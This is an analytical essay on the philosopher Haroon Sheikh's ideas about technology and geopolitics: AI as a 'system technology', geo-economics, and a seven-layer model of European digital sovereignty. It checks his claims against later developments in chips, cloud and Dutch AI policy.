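# Haroon Sheikh on AI, geopolitics and system technologies

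## Technology, tradition and economic rivalry: the work up to 2021

Haroon Sheikh (born 1980) is a Dutch philosopher who writes about technology and world politics. He is a senior research fellow at the Netherlands Scientific Council for Government Policy (WRR), which advises the Dutch government and parliament on major social questions, and holds an endowed chair at VU Amsterdam. He was lead author on the council's 2021 report on artificial intelligence. His work also covers how societies absorb new technologies in general and what happens to states that depend on others for them.

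Sheikh studied public administration, political science and philosophy in Leiden and Oxford. According to the WRR, he wrote his doctorate in philosophy on the influence of ancient traditions on modern societies, and his supervisors included the German philosopher Peter Sloterdijk. He worked as a principal researcher on emerging markets for the investment firms Cyrte and Dasym, and from 2015 to 2018 he headed Freedomlab, a think tank concerned with new technology and shifting global power. According to his VU Amsterdam profile, he started his column in the newspaper NRC Handelsblad in May 2016 and his post at the WRR in October 2018. The ONE Conference's page on him lists his chair as Strategic Governance of Global Technologies.

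Sheikh argues in both of his early books that countries need not become more Western as they grow richer. The question has practical importance for anyone who invests in emerging markets.

### Modernity without a single model

Sheikh (2016), in *De opkomst van het Oosten* ("The Rise of the East"), announces the end of easy globalisation. Since the 1980s, he writes, Western policy had rested on the assumptions that free markets and democracy were the only workable order, that the rest of the world would converge on it, and that new technology undermines authoritarian rule because information spreads easily. He grants that this order had solved real problems, including the unemployment and inflation of the 1970s, but by 2016 too much was happening that these assumptions could not explain. Russia had become far richer since the 1990s and had moved away from Western values, and the Arab uprisings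 had not produced democracies. The chapters move east from Germany through Russia, Turkey and Iran to China, and Sheikh promises to suspend judgement and look for what is reasonable in incompatible positions.

He names directions of change rather than predicting the next order. He thinks state and society will probably gain strength relative to the market. He expects no single ideology to replace liberalism, because regions increasingly claim legitimacy for their own models, such as China's state-led capitalism or the German "Rhineland" variety. He calls this "multiple modernities", a phrase from the sociologist Shmuel Eisenstadt. The overarching change is the end of a five-century Atlantic age, which he considers a larger event than the passing of primacy from one Western power to the next. He also lists digital technology. Governments had begun to worry about the power of mainly American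 companies, and Sheikh expected the nature and ownership of the internet to become a political question. He does not pursue the effects of digital technology because they would take him too far from the book's subject, though within a few years they became the subject of his own work.

Sheikh describes China as the only large country that kept growing after the 2008 financial crisis, and takes this as a reason to doubt that democracy is the best form of government. But India, a democracy, also grew in every one of those years.

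The following year, Sheikh (2017) set out a more general theory in *Embedding Technopolis: Turning Modernity into a Home*. According to the publisher's summary, he argues that ancient traditions persist in the contemporary world and thrive in symbiosis with modernity. This contrasts with the common view that modernity erodes tradition, and that whatever survives of an old tradition in a modern country is a leftover or an obstacle. His cases are state-led capitalism in East Asia, democracy in India and industry in Germany. He calls his method "psychopolitics", an analysis of the logic that societies follow in dealing with modernisation. If he is right, the renewed interest in Confucianism in China or Ottomanism in Turkey may be part of how these societies settle into modern life rather than a flight from it.

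This thesis is hard to test, because almost any country that modernised successfully has some older tradition that can be credited afterwards. North and South Korea share a Confucian past, but only South Korea became rich, so tradition alone cannot explain its success. The weaker claim that a society can modernise without giving up its traditions survives this objection, and one good example is enough to support it. Sheikh's later work on technology requires only this weaker claim. If there is more than one way to be modern, there is presumably more than one way to live with electricity or AI, and a society has some choice between them.

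### The carriage without horses

Sheikh discussed how a society makes that choice in a November 2019 interview with a magazine of the accountancy firm KPMG, *Bestuurder, ken je beperkingen* ("Director, know your limitations"; Leers, 2019). His favourite example is the early car, which people called the horseless carriage. They meant to use it like a carriage and did not foresee the revolution it would cause. Sheikh suspects that people make the same error today when they think of the self-driving car as a car without a driver. It may turn out to be another kind of vehicle, which people will use in ways that have little to do with the present car.

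The example reflects Sheikh's view that technology is like a pair of spectacles, which people look through rather than at and which bring them into a new space. Faced with a new device, people tend to set it apart from themselves and ask whether they are for or against it. Sheikh thinks this question blinds them to what the device makes possible, because nobody yet knows how it will change their surroundings. He thinks they should ask what sort of space it opens up and how to make that space humane, given that it has no norms yet. The space cars opened up was at first full of accidents and health risks. Sheikh recalls people in San Francisco in the 1960s who walked about in gas masks because they supposed that this was simply part of having cars. Societies made the space more humane with driving licences, speed limits, number plates and annual inspections, and he thinks they now have to do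 similar work for digital technology. Companies make the horseless-carriage mistake when they add a digital layer to their existing processes and otherwise go on as before.

Sheikh's second lesson from the car is about monopoly. General Motors, Ford and Chrysler once dominated the world market, and he sees a few digital companies in the same position, so he considers government efforts to regulate or break up monopolies "a necessary step". He is imprecise when he tells Leers that General Motors bought up all the tram lines to bankrupt them and force people to buy cars. A holding company with General Motors among its backers did buy transit companies in dozens of American cities, and in 1949 a jury convicted the carmaker and its partners of conspiring to monopolise the sale of buses and supplies to those companies. The effect of these purchases on the tram's decline is disputed, as many lines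 were already losing money.

The carriage example shows that the name people give a new thing directs their attention to what it replaces, while the car's largest effects were on the layout of cities and the rules of the street. But the example works only in hindsight. People remember the term "horseless carriage" because the car became much more than that. The electric car has so far been more or less a car without a petrol engine, and no one could have known from the names alone which of the two would have surprising effects.

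Treating digital technology as the next car also seems odd if it is a mistake to understand the new through the familiar. Sheikh can reply that the past is a guide to the process of adjustment, not to its result. That seems fair, though it means his history can support advice (expect surprises, start early on the rules, watch for monopolies) but not forecasts.

The Dutch authorities could set rules for American cars on Dutch roads and inspect them every year, and the manufacturers could not switch off cars they had already sold. An online service, by contrast, stays under the control of the company that runs it, and that company is subject to the laws of its own country.

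### AI as a system technology

The council's AI report developed the reasoning of the interview into a framework. Its English edition, *Mission AI* (Sheikh, Prins and Schrijvers, 2023), classifies AI as a "system technology", one of the rare technologies that change society as a whole and that society must integrate over a long period. Earlier examples are electricity, the combustion engine and the computer. The framework starts from the economic concept of a general-purpose technology, which Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg defined in the early 1990s by three criteria: many sectors use it, it keeps getting better and cheaper, and it sets off complementary innovations that raise productivity. Sheikh, Prins and Schrijvers conceded that AI was still too new to be shown to meet the third criterion.

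They chose a new term because economists who study such technologies mostly want to measure growth, while their own interest was in qualitative change. The word "system" also does double duty. Electricity needs generators and cables, as AI needs data and hardware, so the technology is itself a system of parts; and it acts on many systems in society, which have to adapt to it. They expressly deny that history must repeat itself. From the earlier cases they derive five tasks for society, each with its own question:

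- **Demystification:** what are we talking about? People need a realistic picture, free of inflated hopes and exaggerated fears.
- **Contextualisation:** how will the technology work in practice? It needs supporting technologies, and organisations and users who have adapted to it.
- **Engagement:** who should be involved? Citizens, experts and interest groups should have a say in how the technology enters their lives.
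- **Regulation:** what framework is necessary? This covers laws, and also technical standards and professional norms.
- **Positioning:** how does a country relate to others? Competitiveness and national security both belong here.

The WRR's *Mission AI. The New System Technology* (2023), a web presentation of the book, includes debunking "unrealistic doomsday scenarios" in the first task. People who debate these scenarios disagree about which ones are unrealistic.

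The fifth task leads from the philosophy of technology to geopolitics. Many governments spoke of a global race for AI, but Sheikh and colleagues thought the metaphor was mostly wrong. Countries use AI for different purposes, so they have no shared goal to race towards. One country's gain need not be another's loss, just as electricity enriched countries that had no part in inventing it. Respect for civil rights can help a technology succeed, because people use what they trust. No country has managed to keep a system technology within its borders.

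On the last point they cite American controls on satellite exports, and report that the American share of the market for satellite components fell from 90 per cent in 1995 to 56 per cent in 1999. But they date the strict export law to 1999, the year in which the measured fall ends, so earlier restrictions or something else must account for most of it.

They found the race metaphor more fitting for military power, because one side's advantage there is the other's disadvantage. They also saw that economic and military rivalry were merging, since Western governments treated the Chinese telecoms company Huawei as both a competitor and a security risk.

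### Geo-economics

This mixture is called geo-economics, the use of trade, investment and technology by states to gain power over rivals. Sheikh (2021) introduces it in the lecture *Geopolitiek en goederenverkeer* ("Geopolitics and the movement of goods") with a phrase from the American strategist Edward Luttwak, "the logic of conflict in the grammar of commerce". The slides are dated 27 May 2021 but quote plans for a European Chips Act that the European Commission announced only in September, so Sheikh must have revised them. They mainly contrast two ways of reasoning about the same trade.

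| Economic logic | Geo-economic logic |
|---|---|
| Positive sum | Zero sum |
| Absolute gain | Relative gain |
| Comparative advantage | National interest |
| Profitability | Market share |
| Interdependence | Asymmetry |
| Focus on the consumer | Focus on the producer |
| Competition policy | Industrial policy |

Suppose a trade agreement would make one country richer by two billion euros a year and its rival by four billion. The first country should sign if it considers only its own, absolute gain, but it should hesitate if it considers relative gain, because the rival would pull ahead by two billion a year and could spend the difference on weapons, for example.

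The contrast between interdependence and asymmetry is subtler. A standard argument is that trade promotes peace because it makes conflict more expensive for both sides. But the two sides seldom need each other equally, and the side that needs the trade less can put pressure on the other. Sheikh lists "weaponizing interdependence" among his key concepts, an idea that the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman developed in 2019. A state that controls a hub in a network can watch what passes through it, which they call the panopticon effect. It can also shut out others who must pass through the hub, which they call the chokepoint effect.

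Sheikh devotes a slide to the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of building ports, railways and other infrastructure abroad, which is a good test of the scheme. If a Chinese bank finances a port in a poorer country, and a Chinese company builds and operates it, shipping costs fall and both countries trade more. In the economic column, it hardly matters which of them profits more. In the geo-economic column, it matters how quickly the host could find another lender or operator, and whether China could send its goods through another port. If the host needs the arrangement more than China does, China has leverage over it, even if no Chinese official ever makes a threat and the host is better off than before. Technical standards add to the leverage, because a port built to Chinese specifications will need Chinese parts.

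A second comparison on the slides, between geo-economics and old-fashioned geopolitics, is less convincing. Geopolitics is said to work openly and with sticks, through clear alliances and a balance of power, while geo-economics works covertly and with carrots, through ambiguous alliances and a "balance of dependence". That description fits the imaginary port well, but it doesn't fit computer chips. On a slide about chip diplomacy, Sheikh asks whether the world is returning to CoCom, the committee through which the United States and its allies kept strategic goods from the communist countries during the Cold War. Such an embargo is a stick, and it is used fairly openly. His description of geo-economics suits Chinese infrastructure projects better than American export controls, although both fit the definition.

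In the lecture, Sheikh discusses chips and raw materials under the heading "the vertical world order", a first version of the layered model he published in 2022. These examples also show how hard it is to act on one column alone. The plan for a Chips Act that he quotes includes large European factories, which is geo-economic industrial policy. But it also states that the aim is not to make everything in Europe, and it calls for partnerships to spread supply over more countries.

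Economists had reason to be wary. If Europe, America and China each subsidise their own chip factories, they all pay for capacity that a single world market could supply more cheaply, and they lose some of the mutual dependence that gave them a motive to keep the peace. ESB (2021), a Dutch economics journal, printed Sheikh's recommendations for a geo-economic world in September of that year, in the same issue as a column by Steven Brakman titled "Trade and politics do not go together". Some dependencies are still clearly dangerous, so somebody has to identify which ones. Even a supplier with a large market share gives nobody much power over a country that can replace it within a month.

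The lecture is in some tension with the AI report, in which Sheikh and his co-authors called it a mistake to think of AI development as zero-sum. In the lecture, "zero sum" comes first in the logic he wants policymakers to understand. The two can be reconciled by separating the benefits of a technology from control over its supply. Many countries can grow richer from AI at the same time, including those that develop none of it, but they cannot all gain leverage over one another in the same way, because a supplier's leverage is its customers' dependence on it.

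## The seven-layer model of digital power, 2022

Sheikh developed the lecture's "vertical world order" into a full model in *European Digital Sovereignty*, a 2022 article in the journal *Digital Society*. He opens with a remark by the former Belgian foreign minister Mark Eyskens, who called Europe an economic giant, a political dwarf and a military worm. Sheikh then asks which of these Europe resembles in the digital world.

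Existing rankings did not provide a clear answer. In 2021 the Swiss business school IMD ranked Sweden, Denmark and the Netherlands among the world's ten most digitally competitive countries, yet Big Tech included no European company. EU countries scored well for connections and skills on the European Commission's own index, but people can have fast internet and use it skilfully while getting most of their online services from abroad. Each index measures something different, and nobody had a method for combining them. Economists use gross domestic product for a similar purpose, but Sheikh takes the criticism of that figure as a reason not to look for a digital equivalent, and instead proposes a map of the different parts.

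The closest thing to what Sheikh wanted was a new index from the Konrad Adenauer Foundation in Germany, which measured how much countries depend on foreigners for hardware, software and intellectual property. Sheikh looked at capacities instead, mainly which countries have leading companies, because in a global economy a country can buy many parts of a technology abroad and still be among the leaders in it. This gives a more orderly picture but fits his subject less well, because he adopts the European Parliament research service's definition of digital sovereignty as "Europe's ability to act independently in the digital world", and that ability depends on what others can withhold.

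### A vertical order

Engineers call a set of technologies that rest on one another a stack. A messaging app on a phone needs an operating system, which needs a chip, and the messages need a network. In *The Stack* (2016), the American theorist Benjamin Bratton extended the idea to all computing on the planet and contrasted it with the political order conventionally dated to the Peace of Westphalia in 1648. That order is horizontal, with states next to each other on a map and each ruling inside its own borders. Undersea cables, data centres and internet addresses fit that map less neatly. A Dutch hospital, for example, may keep its records in an Irish data centre owned by a Seattle company. Bratton thinks such arrangements undermine the territorial state, and he writes of a first "Sino-Google war" between a state and a company.

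Bratton builds on Carl Schmitt, a German jurist who joined the Nazi party in 1933. Schmitt used the Greek word *nomos* for the first division of space, which underlies all later legal and economic order. The archetypal division is the taking of land. After Columbus, the oceans became part of this space, and England grew dominant by turning to the sea, where power comes more from trade routes and chokepoints than from territory. Sheikh asks whether digital technology is another such spatial revolution. He adapts Sir Walter Raleigh's saying about command of the sea into "whoever controls digital technology controls the trade of the world."

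Sheikh concedes that people who talk of digital dominance or colonialism seldom explain how it works in practice. To explain this, he returns to Farrell and Newman, whose examples include SWIFT, the messaging system banks use to arrange international payments. The United States can use it to watch other countries and cut them off from trade.

Sheikh uses Bratton's account alongside Farrell and Newman's, though the two do not quite agree. Bratton argues that the stack weakens states, while Farrell and Newman argue that network hubs make at least one state stronger. The accounts are compatible if states lose control unequally, with those that lack hubs losing it to companies and to the state that has them.

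The political scientist Milton Mueller rejects the idea of sovereignty in cyberspace. Pierucci (2025), in *Sovereignty in the Digital Era*, calls this position marginal but relevant. It holds that the internet's technical structure undermines territorial rule, that states should therefore treat the internet as a global commons, and that attempts to impose sovereignty on it are authoritarian. The objection is strong against Russian and Chinese policies of surveillance and control, from which Sheikh also distances himself. It is weaker against his own aim of keeping Europe able to act without closing it off. It is also weaker for mines and chip factories, which stand on some state's territory, even if it holds for data.

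Sheikh takes the idea of layers from Bratton but replaces Bratton's six (Earth, cloud, city, address, interface and user) with seven of his own. Bratton's layers serve a speculative philosophy, and "user" and "city" are not markets in which Europe's share can be measured. Sheikh's layers are closer to the industry's own divisions, so he can name the leading companies in each.

### From the mine to the data centre

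The bottom layer is natural resources, such as lithium and cobalt for batteries and the rare earth metals. China dominates this layer. By Sheikh's figures, it produced 60 per cent of the world's rare earths in 2021, and its companies controlled nearly half of refined cobalt, although more than half of known cobalt reserves are in the Democratic Republic of Congo. Poland and Germany have large mineral reserves, but European countries had phased out much of their mining for social and environmental reasons.

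China's share of rare earths had been as high as 95 per cent several years earlier. Sheikh attributes the fall to other countries' reaction to Chinese dominance, and in particular to a 2010 dispute with Japan in which China blocked exports of certain metals. Investment in mines elsewhere rose afterwards. So a chokepoint can lose value when its owner uses it, though China was still by far the largest producer a decade later.

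Sheikh considers Europe fairly strong in the second layer, chips, partly because of ASML, the Dutch company that makes the machines used to produce them. But by his figures, Europe's share of world chip production fell from 24 per cent in 1990 to 9 per cent. The American share fell from 37 to 12 per cent, and China's rose from 1 to 15 per cent.

These percentages are a poor measure of power. The United States made only slightly more chips than Europe, but it led in chip design and in the inputs for manufacturing, which gave it some control over chips made in Taiwan. A share of total production also combines very different goods, from the power electronics, microcontrollers and sensors that car factories need to the most advanced chips, which AI laboratories need. According to the European Parliament research briefing *Chips act 2.0* (2026), Europe is strong in the first group but still highly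 dependent on others for the most advanced chips.

In February 2022 the European Commission proposed a Chips Act to double Europe's share to 20 per cent by 2030. Sheikh thought it too early to tell whether this would work, but Intel's announcement of a large factory in Germany seemed to him an early success. The American company halted the project, worth some €30 billion, in September 2024. Brussels Signal's *Intel cancels multi-billion euro chip factory in Germany* (2025) reports that Intel gave up the German plant and another in Poland on 24 July 2025, and that its chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, said the company had invested "too much, too soon". The German government had promised nearly €10 billion in state aid, a sum that Irene Bertschek, an economist quoted in ZEW's *Intel’s Plans Cancelled Just in Time*, thought immensely high. Other projects went ahead. In August 2024 the German chancellor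 broke ground near Dresden for a plant of the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC (Fortune, 2025).

The 20 per cent target is out of reach too. In *The EU's strategy for microchips* (2025), the European Court of Auditors called it overly ambitious and "highly unlikely" to be met. The Commission forecasts, according to EUbusiness, that Europe's share of the whole value chain will rise from 9.8 per cent in 2022 to 11.7 per cent in 2030. Sheikh's figure covers production, so the two are not strictly comparable, but in an October 2026 briefing the European Parliament still put Europe's share of production below 10 per cent. A target that counts only the share of production encourages a preoccupation with giant factories, to the neglect of design, packaging, materials and demand from industry, which the briefing identifies as part of the problem.

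Sheikh finds Europe strongest in the third layer, networks. He points out that no American company was still among the five largest makers of network equipment, although people often suspected Washington of wanting to help American rivals in the quarrel over Huawei. Huawei's share had grown from nothing to 28 per cent in twenty years, and its two main competitors were Nokia, from Finland, and Ericsson, from Sweden. He thinks European governments did surprisingly little for them.

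He also counts undersea cables and satellites in this layer. His list of the ten largest cable makers included two European firms. Europe was less active in satellites, but it had built Galileo, a navigation system that went live in 2016, despite strong American opposition. This is his best example of Europe removing a dependence by building its own alternative. An unintended result was that China's rival system, BeiDou, grew out of cooperation with Galileo.

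Nothing comparable happened in the fourth layer, the cloud, where companies rent storage and computing power in large data centres. In 2021 Amazon (33 per cent), Microsoft (21) and Google (10) held almost two-thirds of the world market. Sheikh calls this layer the Achilles heel of European digital sovereignty. The EU's main response was Gaia-X, a Franco-German initiative for sharing data under common European standards. It was not intended to create a European competitor to Amazon. Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Huawei and Alibaba became members in April 2021, and Sheikh feared that their presence would endanger the European businesses the project was supposed to help.

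His diagnosis has held up well. *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026) puts Amazon at 26 per cent of the world cloud market in the third quarter of 2026, Microsoft at 19 and Google at 16. Their combined share of 61 per cent is slightly lower than in 2021, but the companies that gained share include SpaceX, Anthropic and CoreWeave, which are also American. The only large European company in the ranking is the German software firm SAP, at around 1 per cent.

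In Europe itself the picture has hardly moved:

| Share of the European cloud market | 2021 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon, Microsoft and Google | 69% | 70% |
| European providers | under 16% | 15% |

The earlier figures come from Digitalisation World's *European cloud providers double in size but lose market share* and the later ones from Synergy Research Group's *European Cloud Providers’ Local Market Share Now Holds Steady at 15%* (2025). European providers more than tripled their revenue between 2017 and 2024, but the market grew sixfold. The American companies were investing about €10 billion in Europe every quarter, and Synergy's chief analyst, John Dinsdale, called catching up with them "an impossible hill to climb".

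### The intelligence layer

Sheikh places the intelligence layer, which consists of AI algorithms and the data they work on, above the cloud. It is less physical than the layers below but depends closely on them. Deep learning, the method behind most modern AI, needs graphics processors, which engineers first developed for video games. The American company Nvidia is the leading maker of these chips. The data are stored in the cloud, so Amazon and Microsoft sell AI services together with storage and computing.

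Sheikh compares two views of the contest between the United States and China. The investor and AI researcher Kai-Fu Lee argued in 2018 that AI had moved from discovery to application, so fundamental science would matter less and data for particular uses would matter more. This shift favoured China, which had a huge population and looser privacy rules, and deliberately used medical records and images of public space to train its systems. The speech recognition company iFlyTek had 700 million users, twice as many as Apple's Siri.

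Jeffrey Ding, a scholar of Chinese technology policy, came to the opposite conclusion in the same year. Ding thought the United States was ahead in fundamental research but had its largest advantage in hardware, because China could not make the advanced chips that AI runs on. A government that wants to stay ahead should worry about who can buy chips if Ding is right, and about access to data if Lee is.

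Sheikh doesn't choose between them. Since October 2022, the American government has in effect acted on Ding's view, with export controls meant to keep Chinese companies from getting the computing power needed for frontier AI. The controls don't prove Ding right, but they made hardware the part of the layer that a foreign government was most likely to cut off.

In this layer, Sheikh ranks Europe level with the United States and ahead of China in fundamental science, but behind both in data, because its privacy law is stricter and its datasets differ from country to country. Europe also has no large technology companies to pay for research. Spotify and Booking use AI at the core of their business, but they are niche players and rely on American capital. European AI strategies were gaining momentum, but their ambitions and budgets were far smaller than those of the United States and China.

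His overall verdict on Europe is inconsistent. In the introduction he mentions intelligence alongside applications and calls Europe "much weaker" in intelligence than in chips and networks. In the conclusion he groups intelligence with chips and resources, as layers where Europe has a relatively good position but a declining share. He gives no figures for a decline in AI. Resources also fit this group poorly, since he had just described Europe as a small producer that depends on China.

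The difference matters because he bases his policy recommendations on these groups. For a layer in decline he recommends industrial policy, which for AI includes laboratories that whole industries run together. Where Europe is very weak, he would regulate foreign companies in the short term while attempting much larger joint projects. The introduction seems closer to the truth, because Europe was behind in data, hardware and companies, and its one strength was published research, which is the easiest of these for others to use.

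Sheikh noted that Europe, like China, relied on the United States for hardware, but he saw "no reason for concern" about access. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration announced limits on the export of AI chips to 120 countries. The countries included 17 of the EU's 27 members, among them Poland, Austria and Portugal, according to the European Parliament's *US export controls of AI chips* (2025). Science|Business' *European AI ecosystem worried about new US export restrictions* (2025) reported fears that the limits would derail plans to train AI models on European supercomputers. A US decision about the chips layer would therefore have limited what European researchers could do in the intelligence layer.

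After protests from industry and allies, the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule that set these limits, and it formally withdrew most of the rule in November 2026. But the November rule also adds a worldwide control, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. Anyone who uses American AI chips to provide large amounts of computing to companies headquartered in China needs a licence, even if the chips were already in the data centre. So a European operator may need American permission to take on a Chinese customer.

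Sheikh could hardly have foreseen that Washington would treat Poland and Germany differently, but his own framework gave him reason for concern. He had described chokepoints at length and had just recounted how the first Trump administration restricted chip sales to Chinese firms. American goodwill protected Europe, but his measure of capacities does not include it. The January 2025 rule also complicates Bratton's picture of a vertical order that replaces the old map of countries, because the rule sorted buyers by country.

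### Applications, devices and the whole stack

Applications, such as search engines, social networks and online shops, are the layer people see. American companies lead and Chinese companies follow, though TikTok is one of the few Chinese applications to succeed with Western users. Europe is very weak in this layer, which Sheikh links to scarce venture capital, risk aversion and barriers between national markets.

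The top layer consists of connected devices, such as smart thermostats, drones and self-driving cars. Sheikh cites a forecast that their number would grow from 9.7 billion in 2020 to 29 billion in 2030. American and Chinese companies were strong here too, but the market was young, and Europe has long been good at making machines. He leaves open whether software companies will take over manufacturing, as Tesla's success suggests, or manufacturers will learn software. He is hopeful about Europe's chances, though a Chinese company bought the German robot maker Kuka in 2016.

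The table gives his judgements as of 2022, with Europe's position as he puts it in the conclusion.

| Layer | Leaders | Europe's position | Proposed policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resources | China | Relatively good, declining | Targeted industrial policy |
| Chips | United States, Taiwan, South Korea, China | Relatively good, declining | Consortia of chipmakers, protection from hostile takeovers |
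| Networks | China, with Nokia and Ericsson | Strong | Skills, research incentives, public procurement |
| Cloud | United States | Very weak | Regulation and standards now, large joint projects for later |
| Intelligence | United States, China | Relatively good, declining | Shared AI laboratories, industrial policy |
| Applications | United States, then China | Very weak | As for the cloud |
| Connected devices | United States, China | Promising | Fair competition, investment |

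Sheikh relies on regulation where Europe has few companies of its own. He cites the legal scholar Anu Bradford, who showed that EU rules often become world rules, because foreign companies want access to the European market and find it easier to follow one standard everywhere. Regulation can determine how Amazon handles European data, but it does little about chokepoints, because it cannot make Amazon continue a service the American government has forbidden.

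He also wants governments to look at the layers together, which he calls a "full-stack approach". Apple makes chips, watches and an app store, and Alibaba sells cloud services and smart-city systems as well as goods, while Europe had separate policies for chips, AI and online platforms. The European Commission moved in this direction in June 2026, when it presented proposals on chips, cloud, AI and open-source software as one package. Evertiq's *EU proposes Chips Act 2.0 and Cloud and AI Act* (2026) describes the package as an attempt to reduce dependence on foreign suppliers. This doesn't show that Sheikh influenced the Commission, since many people had similar ideas by then.

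### Three European dilemmas

Sheikh ends with three conflicts between sovereignty and other things that Europeans value.

High standards can make Europe more dependent on other countries. Many Europeans oppose new mines for environmental reasons, so Europe imports metals from countries with lower standards, which may harm the environment more than mining them in Europe would. Sheikh sees a similar problem with privacy, where high standards hold back European cloud and AI companies. The cases differ, though, because Europe's mining rules stop at its borders, while its privacy law also binds foreign companies that serve people in Europe. A European who uses an American service therefore keeps at least the legal protection.

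Regulation may also slow innovation. Sheikh answers that some rules, such as patents, encourage it. He also recalls the AI report's point about trust, which he finds plausible for cars and power plants but is less sure about for digital services. A social network becomes more useful with every member who joins, so a company that starts early and carelessly may win the whole market before a more careful competitor is ready.

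The last conflict is between industrial policy and open markets. The German and French governments wanted the train makers Siemens and Alstom to merge to compete with a large Chinese rival. The Commission blocked the merger because the new company would have been too dominant within Europe. The same disagreement returned when Gaia-X admitted American and Chinese members, and again over help for Nokia and Ericsson. Subsidies for foreign chipmakers can avoid this conflict because they bring factories to Europe without creating a European champion. But the company can still abandon its plans, as Intel did in Magdeburg.

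## Arguments about AI after ChatGPT, 2023 to 2026

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, less than two months after the Dutch government replied to the council's AI report. In that reply, the Dutch government (2022) agreed that AI is a system technology and not an "ordinary" one. It promised a public register of the algorithms that authorities use, and a supervisor for them. In a May 2023 interview for VU Amsterdam, de Jong's *The West will have to run to keep up* (2023), Sheikh said that ChatGPT had suddenly made the council's questions about control and coordination very relevant, and that everything was moving "way too slowly".

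### The market and the state

His main complaint is that the Netherlands left technology to the market while China and the United States treated it as strategic and intervened when it suited them. Dutch politicians react to crises, he says, and when they look ahead they focus mostly on the economy. He blames political fragmentation and a lack of courage. He considers Dutch investment "virtually insignificant" compared with Chinese and American investment.

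Most of the American money came from companies and investors, though, so a better strategy would not have given the Dutch government access to it. Sheikh's argument about intervention is stronger. By March 2023, after months of pressure from Washington, the Dutch government had followed the American chip controls with its own restrictions on ASML's machines.

The Dutch government has since come to talk much more like Sheikh. In July 2026 Willemijn Aerdts, state secretary for the digital economy and sovereignty, co-signed a strategy sent to parliament (Berendsen, Sjoerdsma and Aerdts, 2026). In a March 2026 letter on computing power for AI, the government wrote that the issue was not only economic, because the ability to develop and host AI models independently affects public values and control over citizens' data (Dutch government, 2026). A 28-page vision on AI followed in November. Its aims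 include limiting reliance on foreign powers and strengthening national security, as Gore-Langton reports in *Cabinet sets out AI plan, seeks partners beyond US and China* (2026).

The largest project is an "AI factory" in Groningen, which combines a supercomputer with a centre of expertise. The Dutch government (2025) put the total investment at just over €200 million, of which the EU pays €72 million, the ministries €71 million and the region €60 million. The defence ministry contributes €30 million, almost as much as economic affairs, so growth is no longer the only motive. The supercomputer will not open until late 2027 or early 2028. The November 2026 plans add €120 million for AI infrastructure, safety and smaller businesses (IO+, *Dutch government charts its own AI course with €120 million*, 2026), about as much as Amazon, Microsoft and Google together were investing in Europe every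 day in 2025.

More spending would not always have been the better strategy. The EU also wants to build a few much larger "gigafactories" to train the most advanced models, but as of December 2025 the Dutch government had reserved no money for one. The consultancy Ecorys had advised it that a single large site is useful mainly for training such models, which no Dutch company could yet do. Ecorys also said that several smaller sites are enough to run existing models. The government may have lacked courage, but its decision was also reasonable given that advice.

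### Sectors and citizens

The council had advised the government to choose a Dutch "AI identity", meaning a few fields in which the country would try to excel. Sheikh mentions agriculture and healthcare, and regrets that the government did not adopt the advice. He says neighbouring countries do focus on specific sectors, but gives no examples.

The Dutch government's *Kabinetsreactie WRR-rapport ‘Opgave AI’*, the annex to its 2022 reply, argued that AI has such broad effects that the government preferred to support knowledge useful to many sectors. This was a good reason, and it followed from the council's own theory. If AI is like electricity, there is little reason to single out a sector such as agriculture. Sheikh can answer that a technology may be useful everywhere while a small country is good at only a few parts of it. The Netherlands did not lead the world in electricity, but Philips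 in Eindhoven did very well out of light bulbs. That example supports specialisation more than it supports letting ministers choose the speciality.

Little has changed on this point. The Groningen factory is meant to serve security, health, energy, public services, agriculture and food, and research and education, which are too many areas to count as a choice. The health and agriculture ministries each contribute €2 million, about 1 per cent of the total.

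Sheikh's advice on AI literacy fared better, at least in official policy. He wants people to know enough about AI to tell what is real, so that they "are not easily fooled". The government agreed in 2022 and set aside €2 million a year until 2026 for digital knowledge and skills, or about 11 cents per inhabitant. It also pointed to a national AI course, a travelling programme of debates and workshops, and new goals for schools. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, added an AI literacy duty for organisations. *De verplichting van de AI Act m.b.t. AI-geletterdheid in 4 vragen*, from the Knowledge Centre Data & Society, explains this duty step by step. The duty concerns people who work with AI systems, so it does little to help a pensioner recognise a call in a grandchild's cloned voice.

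The algorithm register, which the council recommended as a first step towards literacy, doesn't help the pensioner either. It shows citizens where the government uses algorithms, which is useful but doesn't teach them to recognise a fake. Methods for spotting fakes also go out of date quickly. In 2023 people learned to look for hands with six fingers, and image generators soon got hands right. A habit of checking where a picture or a voice comes from should last longer.

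The new interest in strategy hinders engagement, another of the council's five tasks. On the day the Dutch government published its vision, it also answered two outside documents, a national "AI Deltaplan" and a scenario called Europe2031. Its *Reactie op het AI Deltaplan en het rapport Europe2031* (2026) summarises their shared message as a call to act now, so that the Netherlands and Europe keep control of their own future. The ZZD-coalitie, a Dutch group that campaigns for careful and caring digitalisation, objects that these documents represent a minority of entrepreneurs and lobbyists and that the vision leaves citizens out. It suspects "sovereignty washing", the use of European independence to justify projects that concentrate power and profit in a few companies. Sheikh wants a national strategy in which the public has a say, but the urgency that makes a strategy easier to get also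 makes it easier to leave the public out.

### China, ethics and "all under heaven"

De Jong asked Sheikh whether Europeans use privacy as an excuse, and he answered "Absolutely". He describes a common story in which the state directs all innovation in China, the market drives all innovation in America, and Europe lags because it alone worries about morality. He calls the idea that only Europeans think about values "naive at best", since people in China and the United States are concerned about ethics too.

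Sheikh traces Western stereotypes about China to the period when the West developed modern science first and gained great power over the rest of the world. Westerners then came to see China as a country that could only copy, or as a dictatorship that worked everyone to exhaustion. Sheikh replies that for thousands of years Chinese civilisation was by no means inferior. That is true, but ancient achievements are weak evidence of whether Chinese companies innovate now. His 2022 article has better evidence, such as Huawei's rise in network equipment.

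The claim about ethics also needs to distinguish concern for ethics, which may be common everywhere, from the power to act on it against a government, which is less widespread. Many Chinese people care about privacy, and China adopted a law on personal information in 2021, but that law constrains companies far more than the state. In 2022 Sheikh himself had reported looser privacy rules as a Chinese advantage in AI, which can be true even if many Chinese people care about privacy.

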